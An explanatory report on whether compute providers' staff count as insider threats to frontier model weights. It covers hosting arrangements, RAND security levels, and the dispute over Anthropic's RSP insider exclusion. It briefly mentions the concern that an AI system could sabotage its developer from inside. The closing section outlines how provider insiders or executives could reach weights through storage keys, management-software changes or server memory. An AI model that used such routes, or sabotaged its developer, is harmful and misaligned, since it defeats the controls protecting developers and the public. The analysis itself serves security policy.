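# Compute Providers as Insider Threats to Frontier AI Models, and How Security Standards Should Treat Them

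## Why frontier models run on other companies' machines

A compute provider owns or operates machines on which other companies train and run their AI models. Most developers of frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable systems of their day, use these providers. The best-known providers, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, also build their own AI, so a developer's most valuable files often sit on a competitor's hardware. Security specialists use the term "insider threat" for harm by people who already have legitimate access to a system. Some of a provider's staff can reach the machines that hold a developer's model, even though they don't work for the developer. Since 2025, people who follow AI security have argued over whether to count these staff as insiders.

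Frontier AI developers rent computing power mostly because of money and speed. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly four times what it spent in the same months of 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. The company is also growing too fast to wait for its own data centres to be built. In May 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it had planned for roughly tenfold growth that year and might see eightyfold, as The Decoder reported in *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*.

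The big clouds also bring customers. Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, Reuters reported in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). For a young company, renting may well be safer than running its own machines. RAND, an American research organisation, noted in a study of how developers could protect their models from theft (2024) that organisations gain a variety of protections simply by using modern platforms and cloud providers. Renting keeps ordinary criminals away from the servers, but it also gives the provider a way to access them.

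### What there is to steal

A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. During training, the program predicts the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the real text, and adjusts the weights so that the prediction would have been slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Everything the trained model can do depends on the final values of the weights.

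Producing the weights takes a great deal of data, research and computing. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023. Using a stolen copy takes much less. According to RAND, besides the weights, a thief needs only computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture (the arrangement of its parts), which the thief might be able to work out from the structure of the weights. In 2024, RAND priced the computing power at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

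A stolen copy also runs without the safeguards a developer applies to its own service, such as screening requests, watching for misuse and closing accounts. *Security* (Thiergart, 2025), a talk on protecting data centres and weights, added that a thief can remove the safety training built into the model itself. The owner cannot get the copy back. RAND counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing cases at Meta and the French developer Mistral.

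The other target is algorithmic secrets, meaning unpublished knowledge of how a developer builds and trains its models, such as the architecture, the training methods and the settings. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), uses the term "algorithmic insights" for much the same thing. These insights include methods for preparing data and training a model, techniques for improving it after its main training, and ways to run it cheaply. Such knowledge is valuable because it substitutes for hardware. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months.

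Stolen weights give a thief immediate use of one model, which will become outdated. Stolen secrets, such as training methods, can improve every model their new owner builds later, but only if that owner has the chips, data and engineers to apply them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that an actor without those resources may be able to do little with a stolen method except sell it. A compute provider with its own frontier programme already has these resources, so the secrets could be more valuable to it than the weights.

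Algorithmic secrets are also much smaller than model weights. Frontier weights fill terabytes, and moving that much data takes time and may leave traces. Thiergart noted that an algorithmic secret can be a couple of lines of code, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues observe that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call. Access to the weights can also reveal some of the methods that produced them.

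### From the training run to a customer's answer

Developers train a frontier model on a cluster of thousands of specialised chips, housed in one or more data centres and linked by very fast connections. No single chip can hold the whole model, so the developer's code splits the weights across the memory of many chips. The code regularly saves a checkpoint, a full copy of the current weights, so that a broken machine does not ruin the run. When training ends, the developer has a finished model and usually some earlier checkpoints in storage.

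Researchers then load copies of the weights to test the model and train it further. When the model is ready for sale, the developer sends copies to each data centre that will serve customers. Software there loads the weights into the chips' memory, where they stay while the server takes requests. When a customer sends a question, a gateway checks the account and forwards the text to a server with spare capacity. The chips run the text through the weights to produce the answer one token at a time, and the server sends back the answer without giving the customer access to the weights.

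A popular model exists in many identical copies, possibly in data centers owned by several companies. RAND considers it critical to keep all copies on a limited number of closely monitored systems, because many other protections depend on this. Selling a model through several clouds at once makes that harder by spreading the copies across more systems.

Each of these servers is a stack of layers, with one party controlling the lower layers and another controlling the upper ones.

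The bottom layer is the building, with its power, cooling, locks and guards. The provider runs it or rents it from a landlord. The servers inside contain processors, AI chips, memory, disks, network cards and firmware, the low-level code that starts each component. The provider buys this equipment, repairs it and eventually disposes of it. The management software runs on top of the hardware and normally belongs to the provider too. Its central piece is usually a hypervisor, a program that splits one physical server into several virtual ones and controls which part of the memory each may use. Other tools start, stop, move and update the machines.

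The developer's control begins at the virtual machine, which behaves like a complete computer. The developer picks the operating system, holds the passwords and decides who may log in. The developer's own code runs inside the virtual machine, where it loads the weights and runs the model.

The security of each layer depends on the layers beneath it. The developer can refuse the provider's engineers a login to the virtual machine, but the hypervisor that allocates the machine's memory can also read it unless special hardware prevents this. Restrictions in the developer's own layer apply only to what passes through that layer. For instance, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) describes limits on how fast data can leave its sensitive environments, so that copying terabytes of weights would be slow and easier to notice. These limits are a sensible obstacle to an intruder working over the network,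 but they do less to stop someone who controls the underlying computer.

How much of the stack the provider controls depends on the kind of contract. A developer that rents bare machines, with no hypervisor, runs more of the software itself, but the provider still controls the building, the hardware and usually the firmware. A cloud company that resells a model through its own platform controls more of the stack, because it also operates the service that customers call.

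### Why ordinary encryption stops short

Encryption makes data unreadable without a key. It protects weights well in storage and in transit, because a thief who steals a disk or taps a cable gets nothing useful without the key. RAND considers encryption basic enough to include best-effort encryption of the weights in the lowest of its five security levels. The next level adds a dedicated system for guarding the keys and bans moving weights over unencrypted channels.

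The weights have to be decrypted when the model runs, because the calculation uses their real values. A typical step is *y = Wx*, where *x* is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, *W* is a block of weights and *y* goes on to the next step. Multiplying *x* by a version of *W* encrypted in the ordinary way would give a meaningless result. So the server fetches the key, decrypts the weights and holds them in memory, where they can stay readable around the clock on a busy service. Anyone who can read that memory can read the weights, and anyone who controls the software beneath the virtual machine may also be able to intercept the key when the server fetches it.

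An outside thief has to break in to get the access that the provider's management software has from the start. Confidential computing addresses this problem with hardware that keeps data encrypted or isolated while in use, so that the machine's owner cannot read it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly in 2024 that it was a strategic next step, though not yet ready for production.

### Who hosts whom in late 2026

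Anthropic has the best-documented arrangements, because it published a prospectus for a share sale in October 2026. Its February *Risk Report* listed Claude Opus 4.6, its strongest commercial model at the time, as available through three cloud companies' AI platforms (Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex and Microsoft Azure) and Anthropic's own direct service. Claude Gov, a version for American national security work, runs on the clouds that Amazon Web Services keeps for Secret and Top Secret material. The list covers how customers reach Claude but does not show where every copy of the weights is stored.

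Anthropic's direct service also depends on rented machines. In May 2026 the company took over all the capacity of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis built mainly for the rival model Grok, partly to raise usage limits for Claude subscribers.

Published figures for Anthropic's commitments to compute providers differ somewhat. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation* lists about $114.5 billion to Google Cloud through July 2033, $110 billion to Amazon Web Services through April 2036, $44.9 billion to Microsoft Azure through May 2033 and up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reported that Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Microsoft $31 billion "regardless of actual usage".

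Frontier developers also use smaller specialist clouds, whose main business is renting out AI chips. The Journal reported that Anthropic had agreed to spend up to $86 billion on Nvidia chips from two of them, Nscale and Lambda, under contracts that run to 2033 and 2034. The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* also reports a $50 billion infrastructure investment with a third, Fluidstack. These companies have no frontier model competing with Claude that they could improve with stolen weights, but each additional host adds buildings and staff that the developer has to trust.

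Microsoft was OpenAI's dominant early backer and had committed $13 billion to it by May 2024, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Defends Partnerships With Amazon, Google* (2024). At the time, the big cloud companies were supplying leading AI start-ups with both money and computing. OpenAI has since widened its range of hosts. In October 2025 Oracle was reportedly close to finalising two large data centres to power OpenAI's models, at a cost of $38 billion (Chivers, 2025, *AI bubble fears grow as megadeals proliferate*). Some developers own their machines, so the provider's staff are their own staff. Google has its own data centres for its Gemini models, and SpaceX trains Grok at its own Colossus 2.

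Amazon and Google each sell Anthropic computing power, own part of the company, offer Claude to their own cloud customers and compete with Anthropic in AI. Reuters calculated that the two kept about 16 cents of every dollar of Claude sales made through their marketplaces in 2025. Their stakes give them little formal control because, as thezvi explains, both receive non-voting shares. Microsoft also supplies computing power, resells Claude and competes with Anthropic. Anthropic concedes in its prospectus that its dependence on a few partners "creates complex dynamics that could give rise to conflicts of interest". The passage concerns access to computing power, and theft of weights is a different and far more serious kind of conflict, but Anthropic does acknowledge there that its hosts' interests can diverge from its own.

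### Four possible thieves

"The provider might steal the weights" can mean several different things, and defences that work against one kind of thief may be useless against another.

The simplest case is one rogue employee. A provider insider is an employee of a compute provider whose job gives them access to machines that hold another company's weights, such as a technician who replaces faulty parts or an engineer who maintains the hypervisor. They might steal the weights for money, out of a grudge or for a cause, and the provider would be a victim along with the developer. Thiergart mentioned an engineer at Google who left with more than 500 documents on chip design. The engineer took Google's own secrets rather than a customer's weights, but the theft happened at a major compute provider with a strong reputation for security.

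A small group of colluding staff is harder to stop than a lone thief. A standard protection against one thief is to require a second person's approval for anything sensitive, as Anthropic does when its own employees request access to weights, but colluders can approve each other's requests. They can also combine their access, for example when a technician can reach only the hardware and an engineer only the management software.

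The provider could also act as an organisation, with its executives ordering or approving the theft. The provider controls the guards, access logs and approval rules, so its leadership can have them changed. The company is then restrained mostly from outside, by contracts, courts, the risk of losing every other customer and the chance that an employee involved will reveal the theft.

Finally, a state may coerce or infiltrate the provider. A government could compel the company through legal powers, pressure particular staff or get its own agent hired. The company might be unwilling, or might never find out. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing job candidates among the ways to reach model weights. It warns that developers will find it significantly harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations domestically. An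 infiltrator can look just like a rogue employee from the outside, but may have tools, money and years of support that no individual has alone.

### RAND's levels and attacker classes

People in the field usually describe a developer's level of protection with RAND's scale. It sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level should probably withstand attacks in the matching class, although for SL5 RAND says only that one "could plausibly" claim this for most attacks.

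| Level | Attacker class | Rough scale of one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | OC2 | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| SL3 | OC3 | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
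| SL4 | OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, with state support | The most capable states, on their top priorities |

In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. In May 2025, Thiergart informally estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same attacker classes for algorithmic secrets, with separate protections.

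Compute providers fit this scale poorly. A rogue provider employee comes closest to OC3, which includes insiders, but RAND's definition refers to insiders at the developer, such as a senior researcher. A state that works through a provider belongs in OC4 or OC5. The provider acting as an organisation has no obvious place. The scale mainly measures what an attacker must spend to get in, and the outside attackers in the first three classes start with no access to the target. A provider already has the building, the server and the management software. A handful of its staff could attempt an attack that would cost a foreign intelligence agency millions of dollars, so the provider's class depends on whether one counts its budget or its access.

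Anthropic uses a different set of levels in its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Since May 2025, it has applied the security and deployment protections of AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) to its stronger models. Certain insiders and state attackers are expressly outside the scope of ASL-3.

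## The ASL-3 rule and the dispute over who is an insider

A security standard needs a scope rule, which lists the attackers it is meant to withstand and the ones it is not. The disputed wording of Anthropic's scope rule for ASL-3 comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025 and remained in use until February 2026. Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time on 22 May 2025, for Claude Opus 4.

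### Who was in scope

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to apply ASL-3 security once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or could fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at the company. The requirement also applied when Anthropic's tests could not rule these abilities out. The goal was for Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights".

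Because "most attackers" is vague, Anthropic named the groups it meant. It promised protection against hacktivists, terrorist organisations, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime, "corporate espionage teams", "internal employees", and state programmes that attack widely without choosing specific targets. It excluded state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, whether through new kinds of attack or by compromising an insider. It also excluded about ten non-state groups that have a state's resources or backing and can build new attacks from zero-days, which are software flaws unknown to the people who could fix them. Anthropic expected its tests to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase the harm these excluded groups could do.

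Most of the later argument depends on a footnote to "internal employees". In it, Anthropic promised robust controls against "basic insider risk" but excluded "sophisticated or state-compromised insiders". A basic insider "does not have persistent or time-limited access to systems that process model weights". A sophisticated insider has persistent access or can request time-limited access.

Despite their names, these definitions classify insiders by access, not skill. A careless junior engineer counts as a sophisticated insider if they can log in to a machine running Claude, while a skilled hacker on Anthropic's sales team who has no access to the servers is a basic one. So although "internal employees" are on the list of attackers in scope, the promise covers only the employees who would find it hardest to steal anything.

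The standard also applied when another company hosted the weights, as Amazon did for Claude. Even if a partner's environment had different safeguards, Anthropic had to "document how all relevant models will meet the criteria above." The criteria were an analysis of the threats, controls in line with the industry's security frameworks, and audits that included tests by outside experts. But this provision required only documentation, and Anthropic promised the public only summaries of the underlying reports. The standard also kept the same list of attackers, with the same exclusions, at the partner's sites. If the host's own staff are excluded insiders, Anthropic could meet the standard without protecting the weights from them at all.

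On paper, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that it met the standard. It could use temporary measures that gave the same level of assurance, and as a last resort it would delete the weights.

### The change of 14 May 2025

Version 2.1, which Anthropic had adopted six weeks earlier, had the same two lists of attackers and the same duty about partners' environments, and differed only in the footnote. There, Anthropic promised to "mitigate most insider risk" and excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so an insider had to be both highly sophisticated and compromised by a state to fall outside the promise. Version 2.2 excluded insiders who met either condition, and it defined sophistication by access. As a result, it no longer covered theft by an Anthropic engineer who has standing access to the weights and sells a copy to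 a competitor.

On its page of past versions, Anthropic (2026) calls the change "a minor revision, amending a footnote". The change was only a few lines long, but it meant that the promise no longer covered theft by the people best placed to steal the weights. Anthropic made it just over a week before the promise applied to any model, and explained its substance in the policy's changelog but not its timing. Relaxing a standard shortly before having to meet it invites the suspicion that the company could not have met the old one, though nothing in the published record confirms that.

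The changelog gives a separate argument for each of the two capability thresholds. For weapons, Anthropic argued that the danger comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different questions) than from theft. It added that "the relatively small number of employees who might be capable of model theft" did not significantly affect the risk. For automated research, it argued that the main worry is an AI system sabotaging the company from inside, which does not depend on anyone stealing weights.

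The argument about weapons is reasonable up to a point, but one thief who publishes the weights gives everyone an unguarded model permanently, whereas a developer can fix a jailbreak. The argument also depends on there being few possible thieves, and it is worded in terms of "employees". Both details became important six months later.

### Habryka's argument

Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025) that the company was breaking the policy by hosting Claude with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. He posted the piece on the forum in November 2025, the day Anthropic announced that Microsoft would host Claude too. He had sent Anthropic roughly the same argument a month or two before, and Zach Stein-Perlman, who also follows AI companies' safety commitments, had raised the point publicly even earlier.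 Habryka started from the premise that a developer's weights can be no safer than the compute providers that hold them.

Claude was on sale in many of Amazon's and Google's cloud regions, so Habryka inferred that copies of the weights sat in a large number of ordinary data centres, without the extra precautions of the clouds built for government secrets. He doubted that Anthropic had its own cameras on the machines, or access logs that the host could not alter. Even with both, he thought, Anthropic would struggle to verify what the host said about where its machines were. The weights may be at fewer sites than the list of regions suggests, because a cloud can accept a request in one region and compute the answer in another. But there is no serious doubt that partners' machines hold the weights, and nobody from Anthropic disputed this in the discussion that followed.

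In its scope rule, Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams and made no exception for teams at its business partners. If a group at Google took Claude's weights for Google's benefit, most people would call that corporate espionage.

Habryka then had to show that neither of the policy's exclusions applied to the hosts. One exclusion covered about ten non-state groups with a state's resources. He argued that it did not fit, because a host would need no state backing or zero-days to steal from a machine it already owned, and because a list that included Amazon and Google would be hard to keep to ten. He may have dismissed this exclusion too quickly. It describes groups by their capabilities, whatever method they use, and Google and Microsoft would be strong candidates for any short list of private organisations that can find and exploit unknown flaws. Anthropic's reason for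 the exclusion, that the model would add little to such a group's power to do harm, also applies to them. However, Anthropic's staff did not use this argument to defend the company.

The other exclusion covered sophisticated insiders. Everyone Habryka had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He thought it "a big stretch" to include anyone at any partner organisation who has lasting access to the machines.

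The remaining steps concern what a host could do. Habryka argued that a senior executive's order would give an espionage team virtually unlimited physical access to the servers. The team could, for example, make small changes to the access logs, or redirect the traffic that sets up a new copy of Claude so that the copy landed on a different machine. He thought a competent team could extract the weights from there without much difficulty. That is a technical claim, and interpreting the policy cannot settle it.

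Habryka did not think the hosting arrangements were especially reckless, and he was unsure whether good security at Anthropic was even good for the world. He objected instead that the company was not doing what it had written down. In a postscript, he added that he suspected Microsoft's data centres were weak enough for many outside attackers to get in, but stressed that he was "really not confident" of it.

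### What Anthropic's staff replied

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, answered first, writing that the company extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment environments, including clouds, and had made no exceptions. He could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka took this to mean that no host could extract the weights even with an executive's backing, and agreed that, if so, Anthropic would be in compliance. He was sceptical and emailed to check. By his account, Clinton replied briefly that the May update excluding sophisticated insiders dealt with the concern, and added some comments off the record. This differs from what Habryka had inferred, but Clinton's two statements are consistent if Anthropic applied the same standard everywhere and that standard did not cover this kind of theft.

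Holden Karnofsky, who also works at Anthropic, stated that position explicitly, writing that the threat Habryka described was "out of scope for our RSP", as he thought the May update made clear. He also found the threat puzzling. He did not believe these companies had teams whose job was to steal, with executive approval, from partners, or that executives were likely to approve such theft until AI became far more capable. Habryka thought such a theft was unlikely in any one year, but not implausible.

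Habryka replied to the point about wording with a deliberately absurd case. Suppose Anthropic sent unencrypted weights to the chief executives of competing technology companies and asked them to promise not to use the weights. If those executives counted as high-level insiders, the policy would not cover any theft that followed, and Anthropic would have kept its commitment. He doubted that anyone would read the RSP that way.

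Karnofsky defended his reading as the ordinary one. He had searched for "insider risk", and the first authoritative-looking result, a page from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), seemed to him to support it. He also argued that the category makes practical sense because securing weights against people with authorised access is hard for similar reasons whoever employs them. The extra benefit is also limited, in his view, because a company has its own reasons to keep that group small and well vetted. At the current level of capability, he worried mainly about individuals and small groups of terrorists, and he thought security that stops most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain them.

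The two men then discussed how many people the exclusion covers. Habryka estimated that Karnofsky's definition included 2,000 to 3,000 people, whereas he and the others he had asked had expected 50 to 100. He published no calculation, but the gap is easy to explain. The smaller figure counts people at Anthropic who can reach the systems that hold weights. The larger one also includes the hosts' staff who can reach those systems, in person or over the network, and a model that runs in many data centres needs technicians in each one.

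Karnofsky did not accept the larger figure. He believed that more people inside Anthropic than outside it would meet the definition, and he doubted that thousands of people at the partners had "authorized access to model weights".

That phrase revealed the underlying disagreement. Habryka pointed out that the footnote's test is access to *systems that process* weights, not authorised access to the weights themselves. On a developer's own computers, the people with each kind of access may be nearly the same, since those who can use the sensitive servers are mostly those the company trusts with their contents. In a rented data centre, the two groups differ. A technician may handle the server every week without permission to look at anything stored on it, and a lack of permission would not stop a technician who was willing to steal the weights.

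Karnofsky conceded the point about the text. He had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, and had asked around but was still not sure why the policy used the other wording. He guessed that people who could log in to the same machines but were not authorised to access the weights would find it quite difficult to get them out, though he was not confident of that.

This concession matters because Anthropic's defence needs both definitions at once. If the exclusion covers everybody with access to the systems, it plausibly covers a host's technicians and executives, and a theft by them would not break the promise. But the excluded group may then include thousands of people, most of whom Anthropic has never met and cannot vet, and the changelog's description of a "relatively small number of employees" no longer fits. If the exclusion covers only people with authorised access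 to the weights, that description fits, but the promise then covers theft by a host's technician who lacks that authorisation, and Anthropic has to be able to stop him.

Habryka drew the same conclusion and said that his original post was relevant again. He was also surprised by the suggestion that anybody at the hosts had authorised access to the weights. It seemed to him that if Satya Nadella, who runs Microsoft, or Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, were authorised, either could download Claude to a personal computer and study its architecture without Anthropic treating this as a security incident. Karnofsky had not said that either man was authorised. Habryka was guessing at what the position implied, and he acknowledged that reality was probably messier than the RSP could capture.

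### Testing the word "insider"

CISA defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Its examples include contractors, vendors and repair staff as well as employees. So Karnofsky was right that security specialists don't use the word only for employees.

CISA's definition only partly fits a host's staff. A technician in an Amazon data centre has authorised access to Amazon's resources, but the weights are Anthropic's, and nobody at Anthropic gave the technician permission to touch them. Whether he is *Anthropic's* insider depends on whether renting a machine authorises the people who repair it, which the definition leaves open.

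RAND's usage weakly supports the opposite reading. One passage in its 2024 study, noted in the discussion under Habryka's post, gives company employees as an example of insider threats, which leaves room for others. Almost everywhere else in the study, RAND mentions only employees.

The choice of meaning changes the result for particular people. The table shows what version 2.2 promised about three of them under each reading.

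| Person at the host | "Insider" means Anthropic's own people | "Insider" includes anyone with access to systems that process weights | Exclusion applies only to people with authorised access to weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technician who repairs the servers | In scope when working for an espionage team | Out of scope | In scope |
| Engineer who maintains the hypervisor | In scope when working for an espionage team | Out of scope | In scope, unless the job includes permission to read the weights |
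| Chief executive who orders a theft | In scope, as corporate espionage | Out of scope, if the power to order access counts as access | In scope, unless Anthropic has authorised access |

No reading of "insider" works well for everyone. If insiders are only Anthropic's own people, a compute provider's technician who acts alone and steals the weights for money has no clear place in the policy. He is not an internal employee, he does not belong to an espionage team, and the criminals on Anthropic's list are groups. At most, he could count as one of the "most attackers" the standard is meant to stop.

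The hypervisor engineer is the best example in support of the broad reading. She may never enter the building, but she can change the software that controls the memory that holds the weights. She may also have to request temporary access to live machines, which is how the footnote describes a sophisticated insider. Stopping her takes similar work to stopping an Anthropic engineer with similar powers.

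The chief executive fits the category of sophisticated insider worst, because he may have no server-room badge or login, and his power comes from giving orders to people who have them. The usual controls on insiders are designed for an employer that wants to catch the thief, but here the employer's leadership wants the theft to succeed. Calling him a sophisticated insider also creates an overlap that version 2.2 provides no way to resolve. The team he sends is in scope as a corporate espionage team but out of scope because its members have access to the systems.

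On the whole, the policy's text favours Habryka's reading of "insider". Anthropic attached the footnote to "internal employees", so the insiders it divides into basic and sophisticated are most naturally a subset of those employees. When Anthropic explained the change, it wrote about the number of "employees" who might steal a model. Its older ASL-2 standard, printed in the same document, puts vendors and suppliers under "supply chain" and the insider risk programme under "workforce". The best evidence against this reading is that the footnote's criterion is access, with no mention of who the employer is.

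The outside opinions that Habryka collected add little to this. He had spoken to between 5 and 15 people, many with at least some background in cybersecurity, and they agreed with him, as did the chatbots Claude and Gemini. But he chose the people and framed the question, and a chatbot's reading of a contested sentence is weak evidence of what its authors meant. He estimated a 75% chance that a neutral third party would side with him, and offered to bet.

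Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the RSP, and would aim to clarify the wording in the next version. The officer also had to review major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, so somebody at the company should have considered how the hosting deals fitted the scope rule. Nobody mentioned such a ruling in the public exchange. A ruling would show what Anthropic believed it had to do, but it would not change how an outside reader could reasonably have understood the promise.

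Habryka's case that Anthropic broke the policy depends both on what "insider" means and on whether the hosts could take the weights. Neither he nor Karnofsky claimed to be sure that they could.

Habryka proposed three ways to bring the policy back in line with what he considered a common-sense reading. He most preferred an explicit exception for major compute providers, followed by a different word for the people Anthropic meant to exclude. At a minimum, he wanted the RSP to define "insider" clearly, though he advised against using the word at all because people do not expect it to include a cloud company's staff. He thought it "a fine call to make" for Anthropic not to defend against large American competitors such as Amazon or Google, provided it said so openly. Karnofsky promised to argue for a clarification or revision in the next version. He added that the episode had made him doubt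 that so much specific detail belonged in the policy.

### Where the rule went in 2026

Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in the next version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February. It separates what the company plans to do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer lists which attackers are in and out of scope. For models that could help novices make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic says it will "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that individuals and relatively small teams will not become much more dangerous by stealing weights, and that they take precautions against opportunistic theft. These recommendations address a threat close to the one Karnofsky had described.

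The policy still uses the word "insiders" without defining it. The word appears mostly in the plans for much more capable models, ones that could automate AI research. For these, Anthropic recommends protection even against "malicious employees and other insiders with maximal levels of access", and discusses controls on employees and contractors, up to and including the chief executive. All of these people work for the developer. A separate clause would let companies under a shared safety regime stop treating each other as threats to their weights, but it does not mention hosting. The policy now also counts AI models as insiders, since it refers to watching for worrying behaviour by "insiders (humans as well as AI systems themselves)", a phrase that also appears in the August 2026 Risk Report, as quoted by thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*. The policy does not specify whether an engineer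 at Google is an insider.

Four smaller updates between April and July dealt with the threshold for automated research, outside review of the Risk Reports, novel biological weapons, and who may read the unredacted reports. None addressed who counts as an insider. Anthropic used the first update to clarify two passages in version 3.0 that readers had found unclear, so it could have fixed the wording on insiders in the same way.

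Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, explains why the company dropped the old format. Anthropic found fixed lists of controls for future safety levels "overly rigid" and now prefers to set out the argument a developer should make and the kinds of actors that argument should address. It keeps the ASL labels for protections already in place. The policy no longer requires documentation of how models in partners' environments meet the standard, and it does not name the cloud hosts.

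Anthropic moved its description of ASL-3's scope into the Risk Reports, which it began publishing under the new policy. The February 2026 report describes a programme to protect ASL-3 weights against most non-state attackers, "including cybercriminal groups, hacktivists, and corporate espionage actors". The programme covers unsophisticated insiders but not sophisticated insiders or the most capable state attackers. The report does not repeat the earlier exception for about ten well-resourced private groups.

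Anthropic kept the disputed test almost word for word. In the report, it counts insiders as sophisticated if they have standing access to the systems that handle the weights, or can request it for a limited time. Anthropic could have written "authorised access to weights", which Karnofsky had said he had in mind, but it kept the reference to systems. This makes the broad reading a little easier to defend, because Habryka had publicly laid out the consequences of that reading three months earlier. But the test still begins with the word "insiders", and its wording doesn't settle whether that means only Anthropic's staff.

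Anthropic's reason for the exclusion did change. In May 2025 it argued that the risks did not warrant protection against sophisticated insiders. In February 2026 it wrote that stopping them "requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved". Both reasons can be true, but Anthropic went from judging the protection unnecessary to admitting that it did not have it.

Moving the rule also made it easier to change. Under version 2.2, changing who was in scope meant changing the policy, which required approval from Anthropic's board and a changelog entry. A Risk Report ordinarily needs final approval only from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic commits either to keep its practices in line with what a report describes or to track and report noteworthy changes, so it can now narrow the scope first and explain afterwards. Its promise to maintain or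 improve ASL-3 protections limits this somewhat, but how much depends on what those protections originally covered, which is in dispute.

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The scope of ASL-3 seems to have stayed the same. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's reading of the 186-page document, says the standard covers cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks. It also reports Anthropic as saying that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, currently meets the higher bar.

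The August report does treat the hosts as a possible way in for attackers. ai.rud.is recounts Anthropic's view that keeping attackers out is getting harder, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security varies in maturity. Habryka's estimate concerned three clouds. Anthropic has since taken over a SpaceX data centre and signed contracts with smaller hosts, so the number of outsiders with access to systems that process its weights has very likely grown. The report lists ten security controls, and Anthropic redacted the caveats on six of them without identifying which six, so readers cannot tell whether any of the caveats concerns machines that Anthropic does not own.

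Since Habryka wrote, Karnofsky has said on record that he regards a theft ordered by a host's executives as outside the policy, and Anthropic has admitted that it cannot reliably stop people with access to the systems that run its models. The company has adopted only part of the weakest of Habryka's three fixes. The RSP still uses the word "insiders" and contains no exception for compute providers. The February report explains what makes an insider sophisticated, but not whether someone employed by Amazon, Google or Microsoft can be one.

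## What a provider can do to reach the weights

Habryka and Karnofsky could not settle whether people at a host could get the weights out. Habryka thought senior people probably could, but called this a best guess after a few dozen hours of thought. Karnofsky doubted that people who could merely log in to the machines would manage it. Both could be right, because an executive who sets a data centre's rules has a much easier task than an employee who has to get around them.

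### Who can reach what

Many of a provider's staff may be able to reach stored copies of the weights, but those copies are the least useful to a thief because they are encrypted and a well-run provider has a separate team manage the keys. A lone employee on either team therefore can't obtain usable weights, but two colluding employees, one from each team, might. If the provider runs both the storage and the key service, the provider as an organisation holds both the encrypted weights and the keys. If the developer runs its own key service, the provider has to get the weights at a layer other than storage.

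Fewer people can change the management software, and a careful provider doesn't let any of them do it alone. A colleague reviews the new code, an automated system installs it, and a log records who did what. These checks would stop or expose most lone thieves. They are weaker against a group that includes the reviewer, and they don't protect against executives who can tell the reviewer to approve the change. A government with enough legal power over the provider could order it to change the software and forbid it to tell its customer.

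A running server holds readable weights in memory, but often for only part of a model. A thief needs all the parts, from the same version, and has to know how they fit together. This is a modest obstacle for somebody who controls a whole cluster's management software, but a serious one for a technician who services one machine at a time.

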